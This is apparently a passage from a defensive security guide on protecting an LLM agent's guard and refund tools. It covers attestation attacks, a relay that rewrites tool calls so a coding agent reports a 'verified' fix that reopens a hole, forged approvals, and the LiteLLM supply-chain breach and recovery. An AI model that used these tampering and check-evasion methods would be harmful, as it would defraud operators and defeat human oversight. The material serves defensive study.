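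The chipmakers don't plan to fix this in existing products. Intel considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope for its memory encryption, and declined to issue a CVE for the two DDR4 attacks. It says that an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which alter memory. That mode doesn't protect against TEE.fail, which only reads memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected, and repeats the company's position. According to the forum post, AMD also regards the attack as out of scope and plans no firmware updates. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption with a microcode update, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

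Keeping the refund shop's server in a locked building protects the memory of its own enclave, but it doesn't stop an attacker from using an attestation key stolen from another machine. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to sign an attestation with the shop's measurement. A key service that accepts any genuine Intel processor would accept this as coming from the shop's guard and release the guard's secrets, provided the attacker also meets the service's other conditions, such as a login. Chuang and colleagues also showed that they could present a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. A classifier could therefore appear to run on a confidential GPU while running without any protection.

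The remedy is to check which machine produced the attestation as well as which code it runs. Verifiers can limit acceptance to processors they know are in a secure building, and Intel says platform owners can show which machines are theirs through the certificates used in attestation. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have begun adding such checks. Anyone buying a sealed relay from a stranger should ask for them. AEGIS runs on Nitro, where the operator at least doesn't have physical possession of the machine. If an operator runs a similar relay on Intel or AMD hardware in its own office, the customer has to trust the operator again.

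Some attacks need no physical access to the server. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection through software alone. It also lists a flaw Google found in how AMD processors verify microcode, the low-level code that controls the processor. The flaw let attackers load their own microcode. These attacks matter more than interposers to a shop that rents its servers, because an attacker who has taken over the host remotely might use them. The shop should install firmware updates promptly and, as C8s does, refuse attestations from machines with firmware below a minimum version.

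### Hardware that expects flawed code

An operator can limit physical risks by choosing where to keep its machines, but it can't guarantee that its code is free of bugs. In *KingsGuard*, Allaqband, Deepanjali S and colleagues (2026) propose a processor designed to keep secrets from leaving an enclave even if the code inside has flaws.

The developer marks sensitive data, such as a signing key. The processor tracks everything the program computes from that data and blocks attempts to write any of it outside the enclave. Since a signature is also computed from the key, the program needs a legitimate way to release some results. The build tools therefore record the sequences of jumps and function calls that lead to an approved release. While the program runs, the processor keeps a running hash of the sequence it has followed. If the hash doesn't match because an attacker has diverted the program,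 the processor writes zeros instead of the secret.

Allaqband and colleagues tested the design on a RISC-V processor, where it slowed programs by 5.69% on average and increased the hardware area by 10.8%. The design would require new chips, so the shop can't use it on the servers it rents today. It also doesn't address the memory-slot attacks, because physical attacks are out of scope. Timing channels and denial of service are out of scope too.

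For a guard, the design looks better suited to protecting keys than verdicts. It could stop a parsing flaw from leaking the approval key. But if an attacker used the flaw only to change the amount in memory from $140 to $5,000 after the guard had compared it with the limit, the program would still follow the approved sequence to the end, and the processor would let a valid signature for $5,000 leave the enclave.

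## Placing checks beyond the guard's reach

Even in an enclave, a flaw in the guard's code can let an attacker obtain a valid approval for a $5,000 refund. The shop can still refuse to pay if another program checks the refund. Such a check survives the guard's compromise only if it runs elsewhere, holds its own secrets and gets its facts from somewhere other than the guard. The shop can put this to each of its checks as three questions:

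1. Could someone who controls the guard, its host or its administrator account change this check or switch it off?
2. Could they create whatever the check accepts as proof?
3. Could they choose the facts that the check tests?

If any answer is yes, the check won't stop that attacker. The refund server's tag check runs on another machine, so it passes the first question. It fails the others because an attacker inside the guard can get any call tagged, and the server takes the refund amount from that same call.

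### Responses that the provider signs

The model provider could sign each tool call before it reaches the guard. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines this defence against a malicious relay that users have chosen themselves, perhaps to save money. Like a compromised guard, the relay can read and replace any message in either direction, as long as the result has a valid format.

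The attack rewrites one field of the response, then has the same model rephrase the surrounding text to match. In one test, the coding agent Claude Code was fixing a bug in Django, a web framework. The relay swapped a function that neutralises untrusted text for one that marks the text as safe, which reopened a known security hole. All the unit tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix. On a larger set of programming problems, 99.7% of the tampered solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness the attacker wanted.

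In their defence, called sign-c, the provider signs

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, H(κ(*q*)), H(κ(*c*))⟩

where *s* is the session, *t* the turn, *q* the request and *c* the part of the response that the agent will act on. The function κ puts data into a standard form. For a response, it keeps the tool calls in order, with their names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped. Relays often reorder fields or change spacing, and a signature over the raw bytes would fail on such harmless changes. A shim, a small program next to the agent, recomputes *b* and passes the call on only if it matches the signed value. If someone changes $140 to $5,000 on the way, H(κ(*c*)) changes and the shim refuses the call. The session and turn stop an attacker from reusing an old signed call.

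The shim rejected every tampered response in the tests and none of the 694 honest ones. Signing, verification and the optional encryption added about 3 milliseconds to a model response that took 18 seconds. But the honest traffic contained only reordered fields and changed spacing, not the reassembled streams or translations between providers' formats that a gateway may produce routinely. No provider took part, and Luo and colleagues ran the signing program on the same relay software as the attack.

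The signature also leaves out ordinary prose. A compromised guard could still add a fraudulent link to the reply the customer reads.

### Getting the key without trusting the guard

If the shim downloads the provider's public key through the guard, an attacker can substitute their own key and sign whatever they like. Luo and colleagues have the shim fetch the key directly from the provider's domain over TLS. On a network where all traffic must pass through the relay, the key is included with the shim's signed installer, which must come from someone other than the relay's operator.

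The shim also has to know in advance that this provider signs every response. Otherwise an attacker could remove the signature, and the shim would treat the response as coming from a provider that doesn't sign. With the key and this rule, the shim refuses responses with missing or forged signatures and responses from a different model. The attacker can still withhold responses, but the shop will notice.

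*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a similar protocol in which a client can mark the signature as required, and a service that can't supply one must return an error. A compromised guard could delete that mark from the request and pass back an unsigned response, so the client still has to refuse unsigned responses itself.

### A genuine signature on the wrong request

The provider receives only the request that the guard forwards. An attacker who controls the guard could change the customer's message to claim that the coffee machine cost $5,000. If the model then makes a call to refund that amount, the provider's signature on the call is genuine.

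In sign-c, the shim signs outgoing requests too, and the provider's side verifies them. But Luo and colleagues describe κ in terms of tool calls and leave prose outside the signature, so it is unclear how well this protects the customer's message. Their optional encryption would protect the whole message, but the guard then couldn't read the messages it has to check.

AEX can cover the whole request in its strictest mode, but the match then fails whenever the guard makes a legitimate change, such as removing a card number. AEX therefore lets trusted intermediaries sign receipts for their changes, but a compromised guard can sign a receipt for any change. Guan states that a receipt doesn't prove the change was correct or reasonable. The shop could accept the guard's receipts for edits to text, but should never accept them for changes to tool calls.

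### Who signs responses today

No large provider appears to sign tool calls in a form that customers can verify, and Luo and colleagues report that providers attach no verifiable integrity tags. Anthropic's models return a signature with their reasoning, but Anthropic's own servers check it when a client sends the reasoning back. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) describes an incident in which this check failed for customers who mixed traffic from different cloud platforms.

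In *Feature request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user asks for signed responses as proof that a text came from OpenAI. Another objects that thousands of servers would need access to the signing key. The first user answers that a separate signing service could hold the key, much as the refund shop's signer does. Another thread on the forum, *Feature Request*, asks OpenAI and Anthropic to sign replies so that relays can't alter them.

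Moonshot AI, which runs the Kimi models, signs a random value from the client, the time and the model's name, according to its *Verify Request Signature*. The signature proves that Kimi accepted a request for that model, which helps a customer who suspects a relay of substituting a cheaper one. It doesn't cover the response, so a compromised guard could obtain a genuine signature and then change the refund in the response.

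Some smaller services cover more. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* describes a signature over the network identifier, model, prompt and output, joined without separators. A verifier should use its own copy of the prompt, because someone could otherwise move words from the end of the prompt to the start of the output without changing the signed text. Phala's attested gateway issues receipts containing hashes of the exact request and response. The hash of a streamed response covers the entire stream, so the agent has to wait for the end before acting on any of it. NanoGPT warns that an interrupted stream can't be verified. It also found that receipts from one supplier, RedPill, were gone within a day, so a shop that wants them as evidence has to store them immediately.

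### Checking on the agent's side

A coding agent edits files and runs commands itself, so a shim that verifies each call before it runs can stop a forged one. A shim protects the refund shop less, because the shop's guard sends approved calls directly to the refund server. An attacker who controls the guard can send forged calls there without going through the agent, so the refund server would have to verify the provider's signature too.

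Without signatures, the agent's side can only look for suspicious content, which works poorly against plausible changes. In Luo and colleagues' tests on programming problems, the best content detector found 30% of the tampered code when set to raise false alarms on 5% of untampered code. A fixed policy found none. Xie and colleagues cite an earlier study of malicious routers that found ways around client-side policy gates, anomaly screening and response logs.

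A check on the agent's side works better if it uses a fact that never passed through the guard. For example, the shop's chat program receives the customer's order number directly, so it can refuse any refund call for a different order.

### Limits in the tool server

The refund server pays out the money, so every refund has to pass through it, no matter how an attacker produced the call. The server can look up the price in the order records and enforce its own limits. The guard's administrators should have no access to those records or limits.

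The server can also require a narrow, single-use permission. In Leong's sandbox tests of agents that delete files, the surrounding program issued each permission before calling the model and never showed it to the model. It then compared the path in the model's call with the permission. All 83 of the models' attempts to delete something outside the permitted folder failed. In 34 of these, the path looked permitted but contained a link that led outside the folder, so a check of the path's text alone would have allowed them. The program also rejected all 452 attempts to reuse a permission. As with Leong's tests of memory records, these results show only that the code works as intended.

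Since a valid permission works for whoever has it, the guard shouldn't hold the key used to issue permissions. In the refund shop, the order system could issue a permission when a customer opens a complaint. The permission would list the order, the price paid, the card to refund and an expiry date, and the refund server would accept it only once. An attacker who controlled the guard could collect permissions as real complaints came through, but couldn't create new ones or send the money to another card.

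The links in Leong's tests also suggest that the refund server should look up the order and the card in its own records and ignore any description that comes with the call.

### Keys that work at one stage

A tool call may pass through several programs before anyone acts on it. Zheng and Yang's system, CONTINUITY, gives each program a key valid only for its own stage. Their test pipeline has a memory service, a policy gateway and an adapter that turns an alias into a real address. Each signs its output and a receipt for what it changed.

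The chain begins with a root grant, a signed statement of what the task may do. In the finance example, the grant allows amounts from one cent to $10,000. An amount taken from an outside invoice also needs a signed release for that exact value, which cannot exceed $200. Just before acting, the final service checks the caller, the exact action, the current policy and the expiry date, and confirms that nobody has used the permit before.

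An attacker who steals the gateway's key can change $140 to $5,000 and sign the new amount as the gateway. But the verifier compares it with the amount the gateway received, finds a change the gateway isn't allowed to make, and rejects the chain. The stolen key also doesn't let the attacker issue a grant, sign as the adapter or start a new chain. This protection works only if the rules strictly limit what each stage may change, because an attacker with the gateway's key can make any change the gateway is allowed to make.

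A stolen root key is much worse, because the thief can issue a grant for far more than the task needs, and every later check then compares the action with limits the thief set. In the shop, the key for root grants belongs with the order system or in a hardware device, away from the guard. Zheng and Yang's prototype does not include hardware-held root keys or approval by several parties.

To show why the links between stages matter, Zheng and Yang compared CONTINUITY with a simpler system that checked policy at the gateway and issued a permit for the final action, but didn't verify what happened in between. The simpler system let harmful actions through in 65.6% of the simulated attacks, while CONTINUITY stopped every attack. Both systems completed all 700 legitimate tasks. The attacks were divided equally among 32 kinds of fault that Zheng and Yang had chosen, so 65.6% reflects that mix and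 doesn't estimate a real attacker's success rate. When they stopped restricting keys to stages in CONTINUITY, attacks succeeded in 4 of the 128 combinations of fault and task area. Removing the checks on the root grant raised this to 16.

### A second approver

For costly actions, the shop can require approval from a second service with its own key. This service should read the price from the order records and the complaint from the support system. If it signs whatever the guard sends, it is another signing oracle, and an attacker who controls the guard can easily get both signatures.

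An attacker who controls the guard can also deceive a human approver. If the guard supplies the text on the approver's screen, the attacker can show a $140 refund while the approver's key signs one for $5,000. The approver's own device should display the data it is about to sign.

A threshold signature requires several approvers without changing what the refund server has to verify. During setup, the shop divides a private key into shares. Any two of three holders, say, can create a signature together, and no single holder can. The server verifies the result with one ordinary public key. If each holder has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others, the chance that an attacker gets at least two is

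3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. One machine can also fail without stopping refunds. But each holder has to check the refund before contributing its share, or an attacker can get a signature without stealing any shares.

### One forged refund and a hundred

Suppose the refund server now issues refunds of up to $500 on its own and sends anything larger to a second service for approval. This limit is higher than the guard's $200 limit because the shop's staff also use the server. In this example, the shop hasn't yet introduced permissions for single orders, and the second service correctly refuses every forged request.

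An attacker in the guard who sends *n* requests within a cap of *L* can take *nL*. If the server also enforces a daily total *D* for these refunds, the most they can take in a day is

min(*nL*, *D*)

With *L* at $500 and *D* at $2,000, the worst losses in one day are:

| What the refund server enforces | One forged request | 100 forged requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No limit (the attacker asks for $5,000 each time) | $5,000 | $500,000 |
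| $500 per refund | $500 | $50,000 |
| $500 per refund and $2,000 per day | $500 | $2,000 |

The cap reduces the loss to a tenth in both columns, but the attacker can make up for that by sending ten times as many requests. At five requests a second, 100 requests take 20 seconds. To limit the loss from those requests to $2,000 with a cap alone, the shop would have to set the cap at $20, too low to refund a coffee machine. With the daily total, the fourth forged refund uses up the allowance and the remaining 96 fail.

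The total should cover the previous 24 hours instead of a calendar day, because an attacker could otherwise take $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after. If nobody notices the attack over a three-day weekend, the loss can still reach $6,000. Refunds above $500 need their own daily total in case the second service fails too.

### When two checks are really one

Two checks that look independent may fail for the same reason. If the refund server and the second service read calls with the same software library, one malicious call might compromise both. If one administrator can edit both limits, anyone who steals that administrator's password can remove both. A shared build pipeline can put the same backdoor into both programs. The two checks may also read prices from the same database. If the guard can write to that database, it can change a coffee machine's price to $5,000,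 and both checks will approve a refund for that amount.

Even a small overlap matters. A 0.1% chance that a shared build pipeline compromises all three holders of the threshold key would raise the yearly risk from 0.03% to about 0.13%.

NEAR AI, which runs models in enclaves, describes a similar problem with attestation. When the operator both produces the evidence and verifies it, the customer has to take the operator's word for the result. The company has added verification by Intel's attestation service, which NEAR AI doesn't control. But Intel also makes the processors, so a mistake at Intel could affect both the evidence and the verification.

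The shop can find such overlaps by listing the libraries, administrators, build systems, cloud accounts and data sources behind each check. Anything that appears on two lists is a way to defeat both checks. The shop won't remove every overlap, but it should at least make sure that no single person can change both limits.

### What outside checks cost

Extra checks mean keeping the same policy in several places. If the shop raises the guard's limit to $10,000 for a product recall but forgets to raise the refund server's, customers with genuine claims will have to wait for a second approval. The shop could generate both limits from one file, but then an attacker who changes the file changes both. It is safer to have different people maintain the guard's and the server's limits, and to set the server's loosely enough that they rarely need changing.

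When the checks disagree, the server should refuse the refund and raise an alarm, because a call that the guard approved and the server rejected indicates either a configuration mistake or an attack. Adding checks increases false refusals. If two checks each wrongly refuse 1% of good refunds, and their errors are independent, about 2% of good refunds will fail.

Automatic checks add little delay. CONTINUITY took a median of 7.2 milliseconds to process an action from start to finish, excluding network delays and permanent storage. A human approver may take hours, so the shop should reserve that step for large refunds.

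Dependence on the provider is harder to overcome. A shim has nothing to verify until the provider signs, although Luo and colleagues suggest that individual users can adopt sign-c. *VeriRouter* (2026), a design for checking how a router chooses models, also needs providers to register keys and sign responses, and assumes that they don't collude with the router. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) instead puts the gateway's routing in an enclave, which signs a record of the provider and model it used. The client can then detect an altered response or a hidden switch to a cheaper model. Like AEGIS, this approach depends on the enclave's hardware and code.

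The refund server's limits need no cooperation from a provider and no special hardware, so the shop should start there.

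## Recovering after the guard has been compromised

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's release pipeline published a malicious version of the gateway, 1.107.0. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to 27 May, when the company accidentally put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system that runs coding agents. LiteLLM soon noticed, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but it never revoked the master key.

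The key still worked on 10 October, 136 days later, when an attacker used it to enter the agent system. The attacker found a GitHub token there that belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave access to every repository. They used it to collect two more engineers' tokens from the build system, then tried to make the release pipeline take its code from a repository the attacker controlled. Approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker switched the rules off with the owner's token.

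Releases normally need approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this requirement earlier that week to ship fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used stolen tokens to do both.

### The step that would have broken the chain

If LiteLLM had revoked the master key in May, the attacker couldn't have used it to enter the agent system in October. The later safeguards would have helped less. Jensen and Wang concede that someone with the owner's token could have removed the office-device requirement even if it had still been in force. A token limited to proposing changes in a few repositories would probably have contained the attack, but the attacker would still have been inside the agent system.

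After the March compromise, Dholakia and Jaff planned to replace LiteLLM's long-lived publishing credentials with short-lived ones. That makes a stolen credential much less useful, but the October attacker didn't need one because they controlled the pipeline that was allowed to publish. The pipeline also signed the malicious release, so a valid signature didn't show that the release was safe. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the build record named the source repository as `Berri-AI/litellm`, while the real one is `BerriAI/litellm`. A customer whose software checked the repository name would have rejected the image.

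### Downloads and stolen keys

LiteLLM says the malicious package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:20, citing the security firm Wiz. Several security firms spotted the release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), but LiteLLM learned of it only shortly before 13:00. The malicious Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the team had to wake the people with access to that registry.

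*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version. The number of victims may be much lower, because build systems and mirrors can download the same package many times. LiteLLM usually gets about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 230,000 in 100 minutes. If that morning was typical, only about a fifth of downloads fetched the malicious version, presumably because many installations are set to use a specific older one.

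*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft analysis, describes malware that used Python's startup files to steal credentials. It ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM, and collected cloud credentials, SSH keys, browser logins and environment variables. Wiz found that it also queried the gateway's database for stored provider keys. LiteLLM encrypts those keys, but that doesn't help if the decryption key is in an environment variable.

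About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the credentials gave access to. A shop that waited until the next morning to revoke its keys could already have been paying for someone else's requests.

### Looking from outside the process

An intruder in the guard process can write false log entries and make the health check return "healthy". Even without an intruder, a health check mostly shows whether a process responds. In April, LiteLLM's health check failed during short database outages, and Kubernetes killed gateways that would otherwise have recovered. In July, a faulty version answered every request correctly but stopped one provider's prompt cache from working properly. Affected customers' daily spending rose two- to threefold, and according to LiteLLM, the only symptoms were a higher cache miss rate and a higher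 bill.

The provider's bill is a good place to look for signs of stolen keys. The refund shop can compare the provider's count of requests with a count kept by its own chat program. If the chat program made 4,000 requests in a day and the provider billed for 4,900, retries might explain some of the difference, but someone should investigate the rest. The shop should also watch for model use on cloud accounts where it runs no models. An attacker who only forges refunds may not add any model requests, so the shop also needs to compare refunds paid with complaints received.

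Network logs can show data leaving the guard if a firewall or another machine records them. The October malware sent stolen data to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's own and checked a file on GitHub every hour for instructions. A list of known bad addresses might miss both. But the guard needs to reach only a few destinations, such as the model provider and the refund server, so the shop can raise an alarm when it contacts any other.

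Comparing the installed code with a known copy reveals tampering only if that copy is clean. In @IT's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026), the security firm GMO Flatt Security reports that the LiteLLM package contained three files that weren't in the public source code. Comparing an installation with the official package would have shown no difference, because the official package was malicious. The shop should instead compare the installed code with its own build from reviewed source, on another machine, using a copy of the guard's disk. It should also compare the settings with its signed policy to catch changes made through the administrator account.

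Finally, the shop can send test requests with known correct verdicts, such as a $5,000 refund that the guard should refuse. Suppose an attacker tampers with one request in 1,000 at random and can't recognise the tests. With 100 tests a day, the chance of catching the attacker within nine days is

1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 59%

An attacker who tampers only with their own order number would pass every test, however many the shop sent. They could also recognise tests that always come from the same account, use the same wording or arrive on the hour. Tests should look like ordinary traffic, but passing them can't prove that the guard is uncompromised.

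### The order of recovery

Once the shop has good reason to suspect the guard, it should take these steps:

1. Isolate the guard. Cut its network access at the firewall and have the refund server refuse its approvals, but leave the machine running, because a shutdown would erase its memory.
2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the memory and disk from outside the guard's operating system, and save the logs of the firewall, the provider and the refund server. The October malware could fetch new code every hour, and some of that code may exist only in memory.
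3. Rebuild the guard on a clean machine from trusted sources.
4. Revoke the old credentials before issuing new ones, so that the attacker can't use an old one to steal its replacement.
5. Replace every secret the process could reach, even if nothing shows that the attacker copied it.
6. Restore the policy and indexes from versions that the shop can verify are older than the compromise.
7. Re-examine everything the guard has approved since the earliest date the attacker could have got in.

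A second person should start revoking credentials as soon as the guard is isolated, because stolen keys keep working while someone rebuilds the machine. Only the new credentials have to wait until the clean guard is ready.

Rebuilding a compromised machine is safer than cleaning it. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports the project's advice to delete the malicious files without starting Python, stop the background process and preferably set up the whole environment again with version 1.106.2. Even checking the installation with Python's package manager would have run the malware again. A machine with none of the known malicious files may still be compromised, because a backdoor that can download any code can leave something that no published list mentions.

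The shop could refuse to install any package less than a few days old on the rebuilt guard. GMO Flatt Security imposes a three-day quarantine on new PyPI packages for users of one of its products, and says none of those users suffered harm in October. A quarantine also delays urgent security fixes, so the shop needs a way to review and install a fix early.

### Revocation before replacement

The March attack on LiteLLM came through Trivy, a scanner made by Aqua Security. Aqua had disclosed an earlier break-in on 1 March and started to replace its credentials. According to Trend Micro, Aqua later found that it hadn't replaced them all at the same time and that the attackers might have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March, the attackers used still-valid credentials to redirect 76 of the 77 release tags of a Trivy component to malicious code.

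The shop should first revoke the credentials that give access to other credentials, such as administrator accounts and the login to its secret store. Revoking them before issuing replacements causes an outage, but the guard is offline anyway. The shop should then try every old credential to confirm that the system refuses it. In May, LiteLLM correctly put its master key on the revocation list, but the key still worked, which a test like this would have shown.

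The list of secrets to replace is longer than the list in the guard's configuration. It includes:

- the provider keys, approval key, database password and administrator secret
- the TLS private key, along with its certificate
- the callers' keys, which pass through the process in readable form
- any passwords or tokens in the conversations themselves

LiteLLM has seen the coding agent Claude Code put users' GitHub tokens into responses, so a gateway that logs responses may store those tokens. The company first suspected that the October attacker had entered through a recently patched flaw and found tokens this way. Two days later, it traced the attack to the unrevoked key instead. Replacing only the secrets that fitted the first explanation might have missed others. LiteLLM decided to revoke every token for all its internal systems and suppliers.

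A stolen provider key works until the provider revokes it, so the shop can't make it safe by re-encrypting its own copy. Thieves may keep what they take for months. In August, the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive taken in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains.

LiteLLM also replaced the key that signs its container images on 23 October. Since November, it has signed releases without a stored key, so there is no permanent signing key for an attacker to copy. An attacker who takes over the release pipeline can still use it to sign a malicious release.

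Restoring the latest backup may bring back the attacker's changes. The shop should take the last policy its managers signed before the compromise and give it a new version number. It should also find a copy of the index whose root matches one saved elsewhere before the compromise, then re-add the newer documents from their originals.

### Nine days of doubtful approvals

Suppose an attacker gets into the signer at the start of 1 November and the shop finds out at the start of 10 November. The signer approves 100 refunds a day and keeps its private key in memory. It has used the same key for a year, so the archive of signed approvals contains 36,500 approvals. The auditors have only this archive, and the signer can change it.

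All 36,500 approvals in the archive are in doubt, not just the 900 from those nine days, because the attacker can use the key to sign a new approval, date it last February, and add it to the archive. Keeping the key in a hardware device wouldn't solve this if the attacker could choose the date in the data the device signs.

With daily keys, the signer creates a new key pair every midnight, gives the public key to the refund server and destroys the old private key. An attacker who breaks in on 1 November can't sign anything with October's keys, unless the signer derives all its keys from one stored seed.

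An external log offers another kind of protection. A separate service records a hash of each approval and the time it arrived, and the signer can't change earlier entries. This table shows how many of the archived approvals become doubtful:

| Arrangement | The attacker copied the key once, on 1 November | The attacker controlled the signer for all nine days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One permanent key | 36,500 | 36,500 |
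| Daily keys | 100 | 900 |
| One permanent key and an external log | None of those in the log | 900 |

The figure of zero holds only if the attacker can't add entries to the log, so the credential for writing to it mustn't be in the memory they copied. Any signed approval missing from the log is then a forgery. The shop can rely on the figure of 100 for daily keys only if it has evidence that the attacker didn't come back for the next day's key. Otherwise, it has to check all 900.

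The staff can compare each doubtful approval with the order, the price and the customer's complaint. At five minutes each, 900 approvals take 75 hours and 36,500 take about 3,000 hours. A $5,000 refund for a $140 coffee machine will stand out. For a $140 refund on a real order, the staff may have to ask the customer whether the machine was broken.

The number of approvals to check also depends on the date the shop starts from. LiteLLM's malicious release came out 147 days after the master key was published and 11 days after the key's first known use. At 100 approvals a day, a shop in the same position would have 14,700 to check if it started from the key's publication and 1,100 if it started from the first known use. It should start from publication unless records the attacker could not reach show that nobody used the key before October.

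### Logs that protect their past

Forward-secure logging keeps an attacker from changing old entries unnoticed, even if they take the log's current key. The guard starts with a secret *k*₁, and a separate checking machine keeps a copy. For entry number *i*, the guard computes a tag and then the next key:

*t*ᵢ = HMAC(*k*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ)

*k*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*k*ᵢ)

It then destroys *k*ᵢ. The checking machine can recompute every key from *k*₁, but nobody can compute an earlier key from a later one.

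Suppose the log has 5,000 entries when the attacker gets in and finds *k*₅₀₀₁. They can't create a new tag for entry 4,990, because that would need *k*₄₉₉₀. If they delete the last 11 entries and continue the log with their own, the checking machine will reject the new entry 4,990 because its tag was made with *k*₅₀₀₁ instead of *k*₄₉₉₀. They could still end the log at entry 4,989 and write nothing more. The guard should send the current entry number to another machine every minute to reveal the missing entries.

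A Merkle log protects entries only up to the last root saved elsewhere, while forward-secure tags protect each entry as soon as the guard has destroyed that entry's key. This protection fails if a copy of the key survives in a backup, a crash dump or a snapshot of the virtual machine, because whoever finds it can rewrite that entry and every later one. After the break-in, the attacker can also fill the log with false entries that have valid tags, so the nine days from 1 November would still need checking against outside records.

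### Blocking traffic or running without a guard

While the guard is down, the shop can either block all the traffic that normally passes through it or let that traffic continue unchecked. Gateway operators face the same choice during ordinary faults. LiteLLM's *v1.83.3-stable* added a setting that lets a request continue when a check fails with an error.

There are good reasons to let traffic through when a check fails. Most failures are probably bugs or outages, and customers may depend on the service. Anyone who can crash a check can shut down the service if the gateway always blocks, or bypass the check if it always lets traffic through. After a break-in, a bypass is the greater danger, because the attacker already knows the system and may expect the guard to be offline. Blocking also does less lasting harm, since a delayed reply can be sent later but a leaked contract can't be recalled.

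For refunds, the shop can put rough numbers on the choice. Suppose a day without refunds costs $500 in staff time and goodwill. Running unguarded means telling the refund server to accept unsigned calls, which leaves only its own limits of $500 per refund and $2,000 per day. Blocking is cheaper if the chance of an attack that day is above

500 / 2,000 = 25%

Without the daily total, 100 forged refunds could cost $50,000, and blocking would be cheaper at any chance above 1%. So the refund server's limits can make it reasonable to keep refunds running during an ordinary fault. But if the shop knows an attacker was inside the guard a few hours ago, 25% seems too low an estimate, and the shop should stop automatic refunds.

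The service can stay partly open during recovery. Staff can issue refunds by hand through the refund server, while the agent answers simple questions without access to refund calls or confidential documents. The agent may still give bad answers, but it can't leak those documents.

A standby guard would shorten the outage. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* argues that operators need a tested second path, since the October compromise showed that the gateway itself can be the source of a breach. If the shop's second path connected the agent directly to the model provider, it would have no guard. The standby should run a small set of fixed rules, have its own keys and use different software, so that one malicious release can't compromise both guards.
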